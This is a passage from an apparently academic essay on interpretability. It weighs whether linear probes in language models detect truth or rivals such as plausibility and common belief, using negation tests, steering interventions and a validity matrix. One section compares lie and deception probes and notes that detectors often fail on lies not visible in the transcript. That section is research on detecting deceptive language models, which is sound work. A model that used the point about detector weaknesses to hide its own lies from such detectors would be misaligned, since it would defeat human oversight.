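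One rival explanation is that the network was trained only on legal games, so any illegal move is unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity could explain the unusual movement of the activations, but it explains the differences between the three kinds of violation less naturally. Cao and colleagues leave interventions to future work, so it is not known whether the network uses the information their probes detect.

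### Rivals to a truth direction

The truth probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on language models could be detecting plausibility, topic, sentence form, or common belief rather than truth. Researchers have tested these explanations with varying success.

Topic is the easiest alternative explanation to exclude. In the models with 13 and 70 billion weights, Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on the meanings of Spanish words. The two subjects have almost nothing in common, so a shared topic can't explain this accuracy. But true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable as text than false ones, so the probes could still be detecting plausibility rather than truth.

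Negation can separate truth from probability because it reverses their usual relation. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although that makes the statement false. Truth and the text's log probability correlated at −.63 for negated statements about cities and −.89 for negated statements about Spanish words.

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that was not about facts and ended in a likely or an unlikely word. These plausibility probes did well on the ordinary Spanish statements but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were less likely. In the larger models, truth probes generalised well overall, particularly when their training data included negations. This is good evidence that the truth probes detected more than plausible text. The test by von Klinski and colleagues, in which the false answer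 was always more likely, supports the same conclusion for the probes that passed it.

Negation also exposed another weakness. Marks and Tegmark recount that Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that some earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), which cites a similar finding by Bürger and colleagues from 2024, examined the problem layer by layer. Probes trained on statements without "not" were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10 but did well in the middle layers.

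Guessing would give an AUROC of .5. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe scored nearly every false statement higher than the true ones, so it must have detected something whose relation to truth "not" reverses. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it detected how closely the things named in a statement are associated. Paris and France are closely associated whether a sentence says that Paris is in France or that it isn't. When they plotted the activations of their 13-billion-weight model, the early layers separated true from false statements in opposite directions for ordinary and negated sentences, and later layers separated them in the same direction. Two different analyses therefore point to the same change between layers.

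The failure may also depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes the conclusion that truth probes can't generalise across negation, and proposes that the language model matters more than the type of probe. Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes generalise better in larger models fits this view. A claim that "language models represent truth" should therefore specify the model and layer.

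No comparable test has ruled out common belief as an explanation. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements to be sure that the models would know which were true. As they acknowledge, their probes could therefore be detecting what most people, or most educated people, believe. The probes could also be detecting what a listener would accept, since almost any listener would accept that Paris is in France.

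Representing truth may help a language model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. Distinguishing true statements from false ones helped the model predict later words. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false statements along a direction. This result makes a truth direction more plausible before any probing, but it also suggests another rival explanation, that the direction encodes whether the surrounding text is generally accurate.

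### A matrix for truth and plausibility

Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the models. Patching had shown that the activations at the end of a statement affected whether the model called it true, so they added a probe's direction to those activations or subtracted it from them, and measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE".

They scored the effect as a share of the normal difference between true and false statements. Suppose the measure is normally −0.4 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones. If adding the direction raises it to 0.4 for false statements, the score is (0.4 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.8. A score of 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones.

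In Campbell and Fiske's design, truth and plausibility would be two traits, and probes and interventions would be two methods. In the matrix below, a probe is a direction computed from examples of one trait. An intervention result is the effect of that direction on an output, either the true-or-false answer or the probability of ordinary text. The numbers come from Marks and Tegmark's experiments on a 13-billion-parameter model, with the effect on false statements listed first and the effect on true ones second. "Empty" marks cells that their published results can't fill.

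| | Truth, probe | Plausibility, probe | Truth, intervention | Plausibility, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, probe | Over 95% accurate on a new topic | | | |
| Plausibility, probe | Accurate on Spanish words, but below chance on some sets where true statements are less likely | Empty | | |
| Truth, intervention | .85 and .97 | .70 and .54 | Empty | |
| Plausibility, intervention | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

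The 1959 criteria apply only loosely here because these entries are not correlations. Still, the truth direction had a larger effect on true-or-false answers than the plausibility direction, as discriminant validity requires. In the largest model, the scores were .81 and .95 for truth and .68 and .27 for plausibility.

But the plausibility direction had a surprisingly large effect. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because they intervened only on statements about Spanish words, for which truth and plausibility correlate at .95. The probe results separate truth from plausibility much better than the intervention results do.

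Another comparison in their results helps test whether plausibility caused the effect on the answers. The truth direction in the matrix came from ordinary and negated statements about cities. Combining the two should cancel much of the plausibility in the direction, because plausibility's relation to truth reverses between them. If plausibility were the cause, the combined direction should work less well than one from ordinary statements alone. It worked better in both models. Scores rose from .77 and .90 to .85 and .97 in the smaller model, and from .58 and .89 to .81 and .95 in the larger one.

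Number comparisons gave a less encouraging result. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements reduced the scores in the smaller model from .71 and .79 to .26 and .53. Much of the original effect in that model must have come from something that reversed between the two kinds of comparison, which was almost certainly not truth. The scores barely changed in the largest model.

### Truth, lying and deception

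Researchers have built similar probes to detect lies and deception, which are different constructs from truth. Someone who is mistaken says something false without lying. A model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request says things it may represent as false, but it isn't deceiving the user.

The distinction matters because probes with different names may have learned the same thing. Von Klinski and colleagues compared eight published truth, lie and deception probes, and pointed out that some of the deception probes were effectively trained on examples of lying. One of the eight used the model's activations after the question "Did you lie?", and another was trained on 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies. If two such probes agree, they may both be detecting lies, even if their names differ.

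All eight probes were linear and differed mainly in their training data, so their very uneven results are probably due more to the examples and labels than to the type of probe.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark on which detectors often failed on a different type of lie. They did worst on lies that nobody could recognise from the transcript alone, which suggests that some detectors rely on signs of lying in the text. A classifier given only the transcript would be a useful control, because a probe can provide evidence about the model's internal state only where it outperforms that classifier.

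### Which experiments would add most

The test for the board interventions was much stricter than the test for the truth interventions. If a board has ten legal moves, there are about 75 billion ways to choose ten of the 60 playable squares, and only one is correct. A wrong explanation can do better than chance, because altering one square usually leaves most legal moves unchanged, but it still has to predict which moves will change. An intervention on truth only has to move the answer towards "TRUE" or "FALSE", and many kinds of intervention could do that.

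The main uncertainty about Othello is whether the network can use its representation of the board for anything except predicting legal moves. An experimenter could train it to predict which colour has more discs, as Vafa and colleagues did, and then use the direction for "mine" or "yours" to flip one disc in that representation. On boards where one disc decides the majority, the network's answer should change. If it doesn't, training on moves may have helped with the new task in some other way.

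For truth, the most useful experiment would compute a direction from negated statements alone and add it to ordinary statements. Among negated statements, the true ones are usually less likely as text than the false ones, so the model should output "TRUE" more often if the direction mainly captures truth and "FALSE" more often if it mainly captures plausibility. Measuring how the same direction affects the probability of ordinary text would also fill one of the empty cells in the matrix.

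Distinguishing truth from common belief requires different statements. In a short story, Anna could leave her keys in a drawer and Tom could move them to a box while she is out. "The keys are in the box" is true in the story, but Anna would not believe it and the general public has no opinion. If a probe trained on cities tracks truth, it should score this statement higher than "The keys are in the drawer". To check that the probe isn't just favouring the most recent location, the experimenter could use other stories in which Tom tells Anna that he moved the keys but actually leaves them in the drawer.
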